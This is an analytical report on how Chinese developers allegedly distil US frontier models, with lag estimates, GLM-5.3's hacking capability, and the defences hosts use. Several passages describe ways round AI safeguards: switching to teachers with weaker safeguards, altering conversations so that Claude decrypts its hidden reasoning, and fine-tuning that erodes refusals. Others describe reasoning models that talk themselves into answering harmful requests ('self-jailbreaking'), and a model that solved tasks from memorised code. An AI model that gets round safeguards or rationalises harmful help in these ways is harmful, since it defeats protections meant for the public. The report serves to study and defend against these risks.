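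Distillation may explain how Chinese developers keep up with the best closed models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), by the American research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how closely open-weight models follow. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average delay was four months, and the average gap in score was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a delay of three months.

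The estimated lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which is above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Under Epoch's rule, K2.6 can still count as level with Gemini 3 Pro if the uncertainty is large enough. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months.

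Epoch gives two reasons why the gap may be even larger than this. The first is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for the public ones. The second is that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares the two kinds of test and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate it, however, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower a model's score.

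The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, but only in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It warns against applying its results to other abilities.

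Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla based its estimate on data on how long a task AI models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarizes two other estimates.

| Source | What it measured | Date | Lag in months |
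|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | index of many benchmarks | January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | hacking tasks and simulated attacks | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | length of task completed | data to September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Epoch AI | index of hacking benchmarks | October 2026 | 6–7 |

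### Why the lag doesn't reveal its cause

A model that depended on distillation would trail its teacher, because its developer would have to wait for the teacher's release, collect its answers, and then train on them. But a model built without distillation could trail by just as much. Its developer might have fewer chips and need a few more months of efficiency improvements to reach the same level. The developer might also learn from American papers, or from seeing that something is possible.

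The quantity that matters is the difference between two lags,

$$d = L_0 - L$$

where $L$ is the lag that researchers measure, $L_0$ is what the lag would have been without American outputs, and $d$ is the time that distillation saved. Epoch, AISI and Mozilla all estimate $L$. Nobody can observe $L_0$, so a four-month lag is compatible with distillation having saved Chinese developers a year or nothing at all.

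Comparing computing budgets doesn't show how much distillation contributed either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower. Distillation may have helped make up most of the difference in computation, but so may better architecture, better data, or heavier tuning for public benchmarks. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

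The history of the gap is also hard to interpret. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which accompanies an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch's index. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. SCSP, a Washington research group that wants stronger protection for America's lead, warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmarks can't separate Chinese engineering gains from distillation.

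If anything, the timing is evidence against distillation as the main cause of the convergence. The gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1, for which the evidence of copying is relatively weak, and it grew during a year when the US agencies say several distillation campaigns were under way. But American models were also improving quickly in 2025, and without distillation the gap might have grown more. SCSP read its values off a chart by eye, so small changes in them are weak evidence.

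A more promising approach is to compare skills. If open models got much of their ability from hosted ones, they should be weakest where hosted models refuse to help, because there would be few answers to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applies this reasoning to a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart. K3 averaged 32.2% on a benchmark of software exploits, against 76.2% for the leading American models with their filters off. It had come much closer on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that the gap is larger on exploits because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot couldn't collect the answers.

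The two institutes did not draw that conclusion, and there are other explanations. Exploits may be harder, or Moonshot may have worked less on them. Open models also lag by seven months on furniture assembly, which no host refuses to help with. They seem to be about as far behind on hacking, so a larger lag on one skill isn't good evidence that refusals caused it.

### What they would have done instead

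Instead of distilling Claude, developers could pay experts to write training data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* points out that China has plenty of experts who could do this at the level that Western companies pay for. Developers choose distillation because it is much cheaper and less trouble. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from a different newsletter with a similar name, agrees that Chinese suppliers would meet the demand. It predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback for some companies, worst for independent ones such as Moonshot, which have less data of their own than large technology companies.

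Developers could also switch to an open-weight teacher. Lambert reports that leading open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. This would make losing Claude less damaging. Their models could still learn from Claude indirectly, though, because the open-weight teacher might itself have trained on Claude's answers.

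Others expect a larger effect. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Chinese models are about three to six months behind, so $d$ would be slightly less than three to six months. This is one expert's judgement, but it is much more specific than "core" or "crucial". It is compatible with parts of both positions because it implies that distillation saves Chinese developers a few months and that they would still build strong models without it. A few months could matter a great deal to someone preparing for a dangerous capability, even if they have little effect on the eventual outcome.

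In July 2026, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The ban is closer to an experiment. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang argued that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it difficult to pull ahead. AI Under Heaven notes reports that ByteDance also wanted to avoid angering the White House. Zhang acknowledged that giving up distillation was causing the company to fall behind. Such an admission from a Chinese executive is better evidence that distillation matters than a similar statement from Anthropic. But it doesn't show how large the effect is, and ByteDance may recover once it has built its own data.

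### Since the autumn

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic says its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that is right and the reduction lasts, researchers will get a much better test of distillation's contribution to the open models' capability.

So far there is no clear result. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the lag could grow to nine months, but this is a projection. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 65 points to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score that combines many benchmarks. In Mozilla's September report, the best open model was three points behind the leader. The two gaps aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between and American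 companies released stronger models.

Tom's Hardware also treats Epoch's six-to-seven-month figure for GLM-5.3 as a general measure of intelligence, although it covers only hacking. Zhipu had already released GLM-5.3 when Epoch published the figure in mid-October, so most of the model's training probably came before the new defences. Developers can also train models already in development on answers they saved earlier, or on answers that resellers still have for sale.

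Even a clear increase in the lag would be hard to attribute to one cause. In the same months, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because it couldn't get enough chips. Comparing companies could help separate the two causes. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba was distilling Claude far more than anyone else until the summer, while ByteDance had already stopped. If Alibaba now loses ground to ByteDance while both face the same chip rules, the loss of Claude's answers would be a likely reason.

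## Whether hazardous capability and safeguards come through

A model that gains a few months on general benchmarks may not gain as much in dangerous capability. Distillation might teach it nothing about pathogens but make it much better at breaking into computers. The student might also learn the teacher's refusals. Anthropic says that dangerous capability can pass to the student but that safeguards don't. These two claims need different evidence, and the claim about capability depends on how the student becomes more dangerous.

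### Three routes to a more dangerous student

The most obvious way to transfer hazardous capability is to prompt the teacher model for dangerous instructions and train the student on the replies. Refusals work well against this because they leave no dangerous instructions to train on. But this method probably accounts for little of the risk from the alleged campaigns. The companies that Anthropic accuses mostly wanted reasoning, coding and agentic work, and none of Anthropic's published distillation cases describes a company collecting instructions for weapons.

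A student can also become more dangerous by gaining general skill. A model may know many facts that bear on a dangerous project but be too unreliable to turn them into a plan that works. Suppose a project takes $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through the whole project is

$$P = p^n$$

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of its attempts at a ten-step task. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it finishes 60%, even though it has learned no new hazardous facts. This calculation is simplified, since in real projects a model can notice a mistake and go back, but reasoning traces teach that habit too. The hosted model's refusals can't prevent this gain in reliability, because the answers that teach careful reasoning are about mathematics, code and data analysis.

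Other skills are dangerous in themselves but also have ordinary uses. A programmer who wants to fix a bug and a criminal who wants to exploit it both have to find it first. A host can refuse to write a finished attack, but if it also refuses to look for bugs, programmers will stop using its model. Refusals therefore only partly prevent these skills from being distilled.

The same problem arises in biology, where Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to catalogue the toxins in animal venoms and build a system for improving them. The researcher's stated aim was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the same system could have designed harmful compounds. Anthropic's biology filter let most of the work through because it is meant to keep novices away from information on known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably infer a user's intentions in research this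 technical.

| Route | What the student gets from the teacher | Can refusals block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied answers | dangerous facts and instructions | yes, as long as they hold |
| General skill | reasoning, planning, correcting mistakes | no, the requests are harmless |
| Dual-use skill | abilities such as finding software flaws | only where the request is plainly offensive |

### What the student already knows

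General skill makes a student model dangerous only if the model also has knowledge to apply it to. Much of this knowledge comes from pretraining, because textbooks, journal articles and public websites contain a lot of material that could help someone develop a weapon.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested how much hazardous capability depends on pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full collection of text and others on a version without documents related to biological threats. To find those documents, they ran a quick search for suspicious terms, then used a small language model to check the matches. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computing.

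On tests of knowledge related to biological threats, the filtered models scored close to chance, and their general knowledge didn't noticeably decline. They remained substantially resistant to learning the missing material even when the researchers fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

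At least for small models, good reasoning doesn't make up for missing knowledge, and supplying the knowledge later takes a lot of text. A company that distils on a large scale could collect that much, however. The smallest campaign in Anthropic's February report was DeepSeek's, with 150,000 exchanges, which would come to 300 million tokens at 2,000 tokens per exchange. If hosts answered dangerous questions freely, a company could collect several times as much. Refusals therefore protect most when the developer has filtered the student's pretraining data, because a student trained on unfiltered data may already know much of what the host refuses to say.

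Whoever pretrains the student decides whether to filter, so an American host can't make that choice for a Chinese developer. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a user could make up for some of the missing knowledge with a search engine. Hacking would be much harder to filter out, because most of the knowledge needed to break a program is knowledge of how programs work, and removing that would also ruin the model's ability to code.

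Harmless training data could make a student model more dangerous because the student already has much of the hazardous knowledge. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless answers from a safeguarded hosted model can substantially raise its harmful capability.

Anthropic similarly reports from its own research that distilling a frontier model can help a student model achieve dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking, even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures, but the finding is what one would expect if general skill makes existing knowledge more usable. It also means a host can't judge the danger of a distillation campaign by counting the dangerous questions in it.

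### GLM-5.3 and the search for a teacher

Only one of Anthropic's published cases describes a company that set out to obtain a hazardous skill. That company, Zhipu (Z.ai), announced the model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu wanted time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu then released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

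Anthropic ran its own tests, which Kumari (2026) describes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. One test used flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking skills, succeeded in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 at Zhipu's prices.

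The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a harder test of 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each attack had several stages, and the model had to choose a path, coordinate the steps and recover from failures. It completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the tests were not identical.

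The US government's AI testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also assessed GLM-5.3. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and was formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's October 2026 post on distillation cites the centre as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Straits Times attributes the same judgement to NIST, along with an estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. The estimate fits Anthropic's V8 result, since Mythos Preview dates from April 2026 and GLM-5.3 from August.

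Criminals may not immediately be able to repeat what a model does in a test. In June, a researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that many of the AI-written exploits and malware found in real use weren't very good, and that attackers weren't yet skilled enough at using AI to achieve their ambitions. That was before GLM-5.3, but attackers' skill still matters with a model that someone has to set up and direct.

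In Anthropic's account, Zhipu's researchers turned public collections of known vulnerabilities into "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They needed a strong model to solve the challenges and first tried Claude Fable, but its cyber safeguards spoiled their attempts and they eventually gave up. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and to the leading model of another American company, which Anthropic doesn't name. Anthropic says they chose these models expressly because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

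Of the two replacements, the other company's model was the main target of the distillation, and Zhipu used Opus 4.6 primarily to grade that model's answers. This may be how Anthropic learned of an attack on a competitor, since Zhipu would have had to show Claude the answers it wanted graded. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned the researchers' reasons for switching. The unnamed company hasn't publicly confirmed Anthropic's account, which also reflects well on Anthropic's newest model.

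### What made GLM-5.3 good at hacking

Anthropic's October post goes further than its September report. According to The Tribune, the post says that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. The September report describes a campaign before the model's release but does not measure how much the campaign improved the model.

Zhipu says the skill emerged from its own training. Its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain comes from post-training (everything after pretraining). As Zhipu expanded post-training, cyber capability grew faster than it had expected, and GLM-5.3's scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled.

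Accounts differ on how deliberately Zhipu developed GLM-5.3's cyber skills. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Zhipu did not train it as a dedicated security model, and that the ability appeared as the company expanded reinforcement learning and used longer and more varied software tasks. Axios reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model for these skills.

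As with R1-0528, the shared base helps narrow down the cause, because web text already in GLM-5.2's training data can't explain why GLM-5.3 is so much better. But Zhipu's statement doesn't contradict Anthropic's accusation, because post-training is where a developer would use another model's answers.

GLM-5.3 took full control of a vulnerable program in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks from Anthropic's own benchmark. Kumari reports that neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 succeeded on those tasks. GLM-5.3 is therefore unlikely to have learned the skill simply by copying solutions from Opus 4.6. It could have learned from the unnamed model. Opus 4.6 could also have helped as a grader, because recognising a good attack is often easier than inventing one.

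Alternatively, Zhipu could have done most of the training without a teacher. Capture-the-flag challenges suit reinforcement learning, much as mathematics problems suited R1-Zero, because a program can check whether a solver has retrieved the hidden text. But reinforcement learning would have had no successes to reward on tasks that GLM-5.2 never solved. A modest number of solutions from a stronger model could have got the process started, after which GLM-5.3 could have improved through its own attempts. The teacher would then have mattered a great deal despite contributing little of the training text.

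An earlier model suggests that Zhipu can do more than imitate. Zhipu allegedly distilled GLM-5.1 from Opus 4.6. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a post on a security blog, tested GLM-5.1 on ten break-in scenarios based on real vulnerabilities that the blog's researchers had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 overall. The test was small and private, and the source is little known, but if the result is right, Zhipu added something that Opus 4.6 didn't have.

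Part of GLM-5.3's measured skill at finding flaws comes from remembering the original code. Irregular deliberately introduced flaws into open-source programs and asked the model to find them. According to Help Net Security, GLM-5.3 drew on code it had reconstructed from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs reviewed. A model that remembers the original program can spot the flaw by looking for what has changed, which is much easier than understanding why the code is unsafe. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a conclusion it had already reached.

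The memorised code was public, so GLM-5.3 didn't need an American model's answers to learn it. But Irregular had also seen closed models reproduce memorised code, so memory doesn't explain why GLM-5.3 has come so close to them. It also doesn't explain how GLM-5.3 got through the simulated attacks, where it had to move between machines and repair its own tools.

Only Zhipu knows how many of the solutions it collected went into GLM-5.3. Anthropic's total of 3.4 million exchanges for Zhipu covers every kind of request and excludes traffic to the other company's model. GLM-5.2 shares its base with GLM-5.3 and its weights are public, so an outside laboratory with enough computing power could still train it by reinforcement learning on similar challenges, without any teacher's solutions, and compare the result with GLM-5.3. If the two performed about equally well, Zhipu's explanation would be much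 more believable. If GLM-5.2 improved little, that would favour Anthropic's explanation, though the laboratory's training methods might be worse than Zhipu's.

The case also weakens the theory that filters on American models explain Kimi K3's poor results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Only a month after K3 appeared, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came much closer to the leading American models. Fable's safeguards may well have kept its answers out of GLM-5.3, as Anthropic says. If so, either Zhipu got what it needed from another host with weaker safeguards, or it didn't need to distill from an American model at all. Stronger refusals elsewhere would have made a difference only if the first explanation is right.

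### How refusals pass to a student or disappear

A student model can learn to refuse requests because refusals are text like any other. Gudibande and colleagues' imitators of ChatGPT did so to some extent. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used this deliberately in *RealSafe-R1* (2025). They had R1 write 15,000 reasoning traces that deal with dangerous requests safely, then trained R1's distilled students on them. The students became safer and kept their reasoning ability.

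Most distillers would end up with few of the teacher's refusals in their training data, even without trying to remove them. They ask about code and mathematics, and such questions are unlikely to trigger refusals. A refusal contains no solution, so a developer who keeps only correct solutions discards it along with the wrong answers. A developer who wants a compliant student can also search for refusals and delete them.

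Some of a host's safeguards can't pass to the student because they aren't part of the model's behaviour. These include filters that run beside the model, identity checks and bans on abusive accounts. At most, the distiller sees that a request has failed. Anthropic's claim that its robust safeguards do not transfer is certainly true of these measures, but whether the refusals trained into Claude transfer depends on what the distiller asks and which answers it keeps. Anthropic's February statement that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards was more careful.

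The student may also have learned to refuse some requests in earlier safety training, and training on harmless examples can weaken that tendency. The text-only loss measures only how well the student predicts the teacher's answers. If every example answers the question and none contains a refusal, training makes the student more likely to answer in general, and the loss doesn't go up when the student becomes less willing to refuse.

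*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on widely used collections of ordinary instructions made them more likely to answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmful examples had a much larger effect.

### R1's students compared with their starting points

Of DeepSeek's six distilled models, only the 70-billion-parameter one allows a useful before-and-after comparison of refusals. It started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained to refuse dangerous requests. DeepSeek built the other five from base models, which had not been through chatbot safety training and so had few refusals to lose.

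*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that this student was consistently less safe than the Llama model it came from. It also found that models with stronger reasoning could do more harm when they answered an unsafe question, because their answers were more useful. Distillation from R1 therefore made the Llama model more likely to help with dangerous requests and more capable of doing so.

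*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions in Chinese before and after distillation, and concluded that distillation had made them less safe. Additional safety training then made the distilled models considerably safer without a notable loss of reasoning ability.

Neither comparison shows exactly why the students got worse. R1 was not a very safe teacher, as DeepSeek's own test of the unfiltered model showed. The students may have copied R1's tendency to answer harmful requests, or they may have become less likely to refuse simply because they were trained on so much mathematics and code.

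*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) offers better evidence that harmless examples can do this. It studied models that had learned to reason from mathematics or code, including R1's students and s1.1, a version of s1 trained on R1's traces. These models often recognised in their reasoning that a request was harmful, then produced a justification for answering it. For instance, they might assume that someone asking how to steal credit card details was testing a shop's security, though the user hadn't said so. Training on mathematics or code may teach a model to keep reasoning until it finds a way to answer, even when it has recognised that the request is harmful.

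Yong and Bach also found that including very little safety reasoning in the training data was enough to keep the models safe. A developer who distils another company's model can therefore preserve refusals with little extra work. If the student model lacks them, the developer probably didn't check or didn't care. The loss of safeguards is thus a weaker argument against distillation as a technique than Anthropic suggests, though it remains a fair criticism of developers who don't do that work.

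A 2026 assessment by the American centre CAISI found that the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on the American comparison models. But GLM-5.2 may be harder to manipulate through prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. Zhipu's models evidently have some safeguards, whether or not any of them came from Claude.

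GLM-5.3 did no better, refusing none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests despite Zhipu's two weeks of extra safety work. Kumari reports that it still performed most of its normal tasks after Anthropic's researchers altered its weights to weaken its refusals. That result would probably have been much the same if GLM-5.3 had inherited all of Claude's refusals. Good refusals in the student model would still protect people who use it as released, including companies that build products on it without thinking about safety.

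### Traits hidden in harmless data

Refusals and dangerous instructions are visible in the training data, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a student model can also pick up traits from data that appears unrelated to those traits.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers made a model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, though the word "owl" never appeared in its training examples.

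The same thing happened with a more worrying trait, when the teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. This teacher also generated numbers, and the researchers removed those with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Its student still gave malicious answers to almost 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers.

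The explanation is mathematical, and it depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change to those weights, $\Delta_T$. For any input $x$, let $J(x)$ describe how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

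$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J(x)\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the change affects how the teacher writes numbers at all, training the student to imitate those numbers moves it towards the whole change, including the preference for owls.

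The argument doesn't hold if the models start from different weights. A setting that produces a preference for owls in one network may do something unrelated in another, and networks of different sizes don't have matching settings. The researchers demonstrated this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained a student only to imitate some of the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It learned to recognise more than half of the digits correctly if it had started from the teacher's initial weights, but not if it had started from different ones.

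The same limit appeared in language models. Traits generally did not pass between models built on different base models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5, but they did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights.

Different companies trained Claude, Qwen and GLM separately, and Anthropic has never released Claude's weights for others to start from. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to pass a hidden trait from Claude to a Chinese model, whether dangerous or one Anthropic would want to preserve. A model trained to imitate Claude's answers can still learn what they openly show, such as a tone, a political slant or a habit of complying.

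The finding matters more inside a single company. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base, so if Zhipu trains one on the other's outputs, an undesirable trait could pass between them through data that looks clean. The same could happen when someone fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model on text from an altered copy of it. In both cases, removing dangerous answers from the data wouldn't be enough to stop the trait from passing.

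## Controls on what outputs reveal

A host controls what its own model sends out, but not which base model a distiller uses or whether the distiller keeps refusals in the training data. The host can hide part of the text, block people who seem to be harvesting it, make it poor training material, or mark it so that a copy can be recognised later. All of these measures also burden honest customers, because researchers and distillers often ask for the same thing.

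### Hidden and summarised reasoning

The simplest control is to send customers less information. Token probabilities were once widely available, but many hosts have restricted them because of the risk of extraction, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold their models' reasoning traces and return only summaries. This removes the worked steps that make traces such good training data, but it also makes it harder for honest users to see where a long piece of reasoning went wrong.

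In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the summaries reveal enough to train a student model. They began with an open-weight teacher so that they could compare summaries with full traces. They trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the full traces and another on imitation traces, which a weak model had written from the summaries and final answers. The second copy did worse at first, but the difference almost disappeared after both went through reinforcement learning. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

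The imitation traces don't have to be good, because reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success to reward. Suppose a student solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time and makes 16 attempts, as in DeepSeek's training. The chance that at least one is right is 1.6%, so there is almost never a success to reward. If rough traces raise the student's success rate to 2%, that chance rises to 28%, and reinforcement learning can then improve the success rate further. These success rates are invented, but Javaheri and colleagues found the same pattern: distillation mainly widened the range of problems that a student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably.

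The student models were small and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not fully apply to the companies accused of distilling Claude. Still, those companies all have the means to do reinforcement learning. A host could make its summaries vaguer, but the final answer often contains the steps too. For example, someone who asks for a proof needs all of it, whether they want to publish it or train a model on it.

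### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

Hidden reasoning traces can also leak. When a developer's software holds a long conversation with Claude, Anthropic returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the software sends back with each new request so that Claude has the full context. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that people could alter the conversation before a block and get Claude to decrypt and print the block's contents. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Panfilov and colleagues found a related weakness, in which a cheaper model reads out the reasoning of a stronger model from the same family.

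Anthropic now checks that each encrypted reasoning block comes back with the conversation that produced it, and returns an error if it doesn't. It also restricts moving reasoning from its advanced models to models with weaker safeguards. On four of its newest models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so if Anthropic bans a distiller's account, the encrypted reasoning in the distiller's transcripts is much less useful elsewhere.

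Honest developers also edit earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it or change the tools available to the model. Some of them now have to either rewrite their software or let the system drop the affected reasoning, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase the amount of text Claude generates and customers pay for. Anthropic first applied the restriction to accounts created since 31 August 2026, where it sees the most abuse. Older accounts are exempt except on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so a distiller with access to an older account can avoid the restriction on other models.

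OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test of similar attacks, in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. If 0.2% is the success rate per attempt, a distiller would need about 500 attempts for each trace. A million attempts would still yield about 2,000 traces, twice as many as the s1 experiment used, so the host also has to limit the number of attempts.

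### Classifiers for extraction attempts

One way to limit what outputs reveal is to detect requests that try to extract hidden reasoning. Anthropic does this with a two-stage classifier, which it introduced on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several Opus and Fable models. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French account of Anthropic's October post, reports that teams inside and outside the company attacked the classifier and that Anthropic then fixed the gaps they found. Less advanced models don't necessarily have this protection.

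Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of honest requests it wrongly blocks, below 0.1%. That is low for a filter but still allows up to 100,000 wrong blocks in 100 million honest requests. The share of blocks that are mistakes depends on how common extraction attempts are. The table assumes 100 million honest requests, a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1%, and an invented detection rate of 95% for real extraction attempts.

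| Extraction attempts | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.5 million | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 950,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 100,000 | 91% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. If it leads distillers to give up, conditions move towards the bottom row, where most of the people it blocks are innocent. The mistakes probably won't be spread evenly. A developer whose product legitimately asks Claude to explain work it did earlier could be blocked every day, while most customers never notice the classifier.

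Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers. This is a sensible response to attackers who need hundreds of attempts per trace, because it makes repeated probing expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that honest customers can also be billed for blocked requests.

Classifiers that restrict one dangerous subject face an easier trade-off, because most customers need careful reasoning but not help breaking into computers. Javaheri and colleagues are generally pessimistic about filtering individual answers, but they consider Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which reportedly frustrated Zhipu, a sensible exception.

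### Linking accounts

Such a classifier cannot detect a distiller who asks ordinary questions and keeps the answers, so the host also has to link related accounts, using signals such as shared payment methods and timing.

Javaheri and colleagues think this is the most promising direction for future defences, though they judged from the published reports that hosts were detecting campaigns only in hindsight. Anthropic has since become faster. According to KultureGeek, it says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after an operation began. But in two hours, a distiller working at the peak rate that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, would still collect about 250,000 exchanges, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in its entire February report.

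Bans also cost the host money. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Honest customers can lose their accounts because they share a payment service or a network with a distiller, and a host that combines more signals has to know more about all its customers.

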